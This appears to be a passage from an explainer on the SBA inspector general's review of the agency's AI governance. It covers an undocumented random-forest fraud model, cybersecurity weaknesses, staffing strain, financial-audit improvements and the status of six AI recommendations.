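The inspector general also gave new details about the machine-learning tool that the SBA had left out of its inventories. A contractor built it as a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, and trained it on 20,000 loans that people had reviewed. The reviewers had marked only 275 of those loans, or 1.4 percent, as needing further analysis. The SBA then used the model to assess 129,000 loans.

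With so few marked loans, accuracy alone is a poor measure of the model. A model that cleared every loan would have agreed with the human reviewers 98.6 percent of the time while missing every problem loan. The inspector general does not report how many problem loans the SBA's model caught. Some of the factors that model used were "not clearly explained to GAO or OIG." If the SBA cannot explain its next fraud model any better, an independent reviewer will struggle to assess it, even if the agency's written process is good.

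The SBA has had similar trouble with ordinary software. In September 2022 the inspector general recommended that it enforce the use of a traceability matrix, which links each requirement for a system to evidence that the system meets it. That recommendation was still open in March 2026. In November 2024 GAO reported that the SBA had not followed leading practices for cybersecurity, risk management and IT governance when it moved to a new platform for certifying federal contractors. The agency had no cybersecurity risk management plan for the platform and had not properly traced the platform's design.

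The office published its list in mid-October every year from 2019 through 2024, according to SBA OIG's *Report on the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges*. The 2026 edition came two months later than usual, and no fiscal year 2027 edition appears to be out as of early December 2026.

### Does the SBA have enough people?

The inspector general's December 2025 list mentions "organizational restructuring and workforce reductions" at the SBA but gives no figures. The effect on AI is clearer from the turnover among chief information officers and the loss of the staff who ran the AI inventory.

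Hartley Caldwell, who is both Chief Information Officer and Chief AI Officer, has to lead much of the work. Combining the jobs can make sense at a small agency because the same person can require program offices to report their AI and build that requirement into the systems for buying and tracking software. But Caldwell's office also has to handle old security recommendations, many of the new ones, the move to ServiceNow and GAO's recommendation on the AI inventory. Urgent security work could easily take priority over AI policy.

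A deputy administrator who chaired the AI governance board could reduce Caldwell's workload by assigning some of it to other offices, but only if the board meets. Lawyers could draft the rules on appeals, for example, and loan officials could describe how staff use a fraud flag.

The inspector general's office is shrinking too, so it will have fewer people to check on the work. Confirming that a strategy exists takes much less time than finding unreported AI tools or testing whether staff really review a model's flags, so the office may have to rely more on the SBA's own documents.

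### Where the SBA has improved

The best evidence that the SBA can fix long-standing problems comes from its financial audits. In January 2025 it adopted a new strategy to correct the weaknesses auditors had found. In the audit for that fiscal year, material weaknesses, the most serious kind of control problem, fell from seven to four. The SBA fixed two and reduced another to a less serious category.

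The two repaired weaknesses are relevant to AI. According to SBA OIG's *Independent Auditors Report SBA's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statements*, one involved general IT controls and the other involved how the SBA evaluated its outside service providers. These repairs are compatible with the poor security ratings from the same year because a financial audit concentrates on controls that affect the accounts, while the security evaluation covers the wider information security program.

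The improvement was only partial. For the sixth year in a row, the auditors could not get enough evidence to give an opinion on the SBA's balance sheet. Much of the problem came from missing documentation for pandemic loans, and better IT controls in 2025 could not easily fix that.

The SBA has made some progress on security too. At the end of March 2026, the inspector general counted 17 open recommendations from the four earlier security evaluations. The May report counted 13, so the agency had apparently closed four. The November evaluation found improvements in contingency planning and in identity and access management, one of the areas that had declined the year before. Security training and the monitoring of suppliers' cybersecurity risks still had shortcomings.

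The agency can also do its central work well. After deadly storms in Missouri and Kentucky in May 2025, the inspector general found that the SBA mobilized quickly, kept enough staff in place and decided every disaster loan application within 31 days, and made no recommendations. Unlike disaster lending, AI governance at the SBA has not had experienced staff, a clear goal or a public that notices delays, though the advisory and the bills in Congress have brought it more attention.

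The financial audits may be the better comparison, since that work is also technical and mostly invisible to borrowers. The SBA's leaders made a clean audit a priority in February 2025, and the agency had a strategy with specific targets. They also called cybersecurity a priority, but the results were mixed. Support from leaders probably helps, but the SBA also needs to assign specific tasks and deadlines to particular people.

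### What has happened since the advisory?

By early December 2026, about ten weeks after the advisory came out, the SBA had not publicly reported progress on any of the six recommendations, and the inspector general had not announced closing any. GAO's separate recommendation on the inventory covers much of the same work, so one well-designed process could satisfy both GAO and the inspector general.

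Ten weeks of public silence is only weak evidence that the SBA has not acted. The board could have met without an announcement, and staff could be drafting the strategy now. Officials may also need several rounds of review before publishing anything. The inspector general's next regular report to Congress will add little, because it covers the six months that ended on September 30, two days after the advisory. The first report to cover a substantial period of follow-up will run through March 2027. It may appear around the end of that April, since the office dated this year's equivalent April 30.

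The recommendations on the charter and the generative AI policy will likely be among the first to close, since the SBA can show the inspector general the finished documents and proof that the board has met. The inventory will be harder to complete because every office has to report its tools. The process for identifying high-impact AI may be the hardest to judge, because a written procedure would not show how officials apply it.
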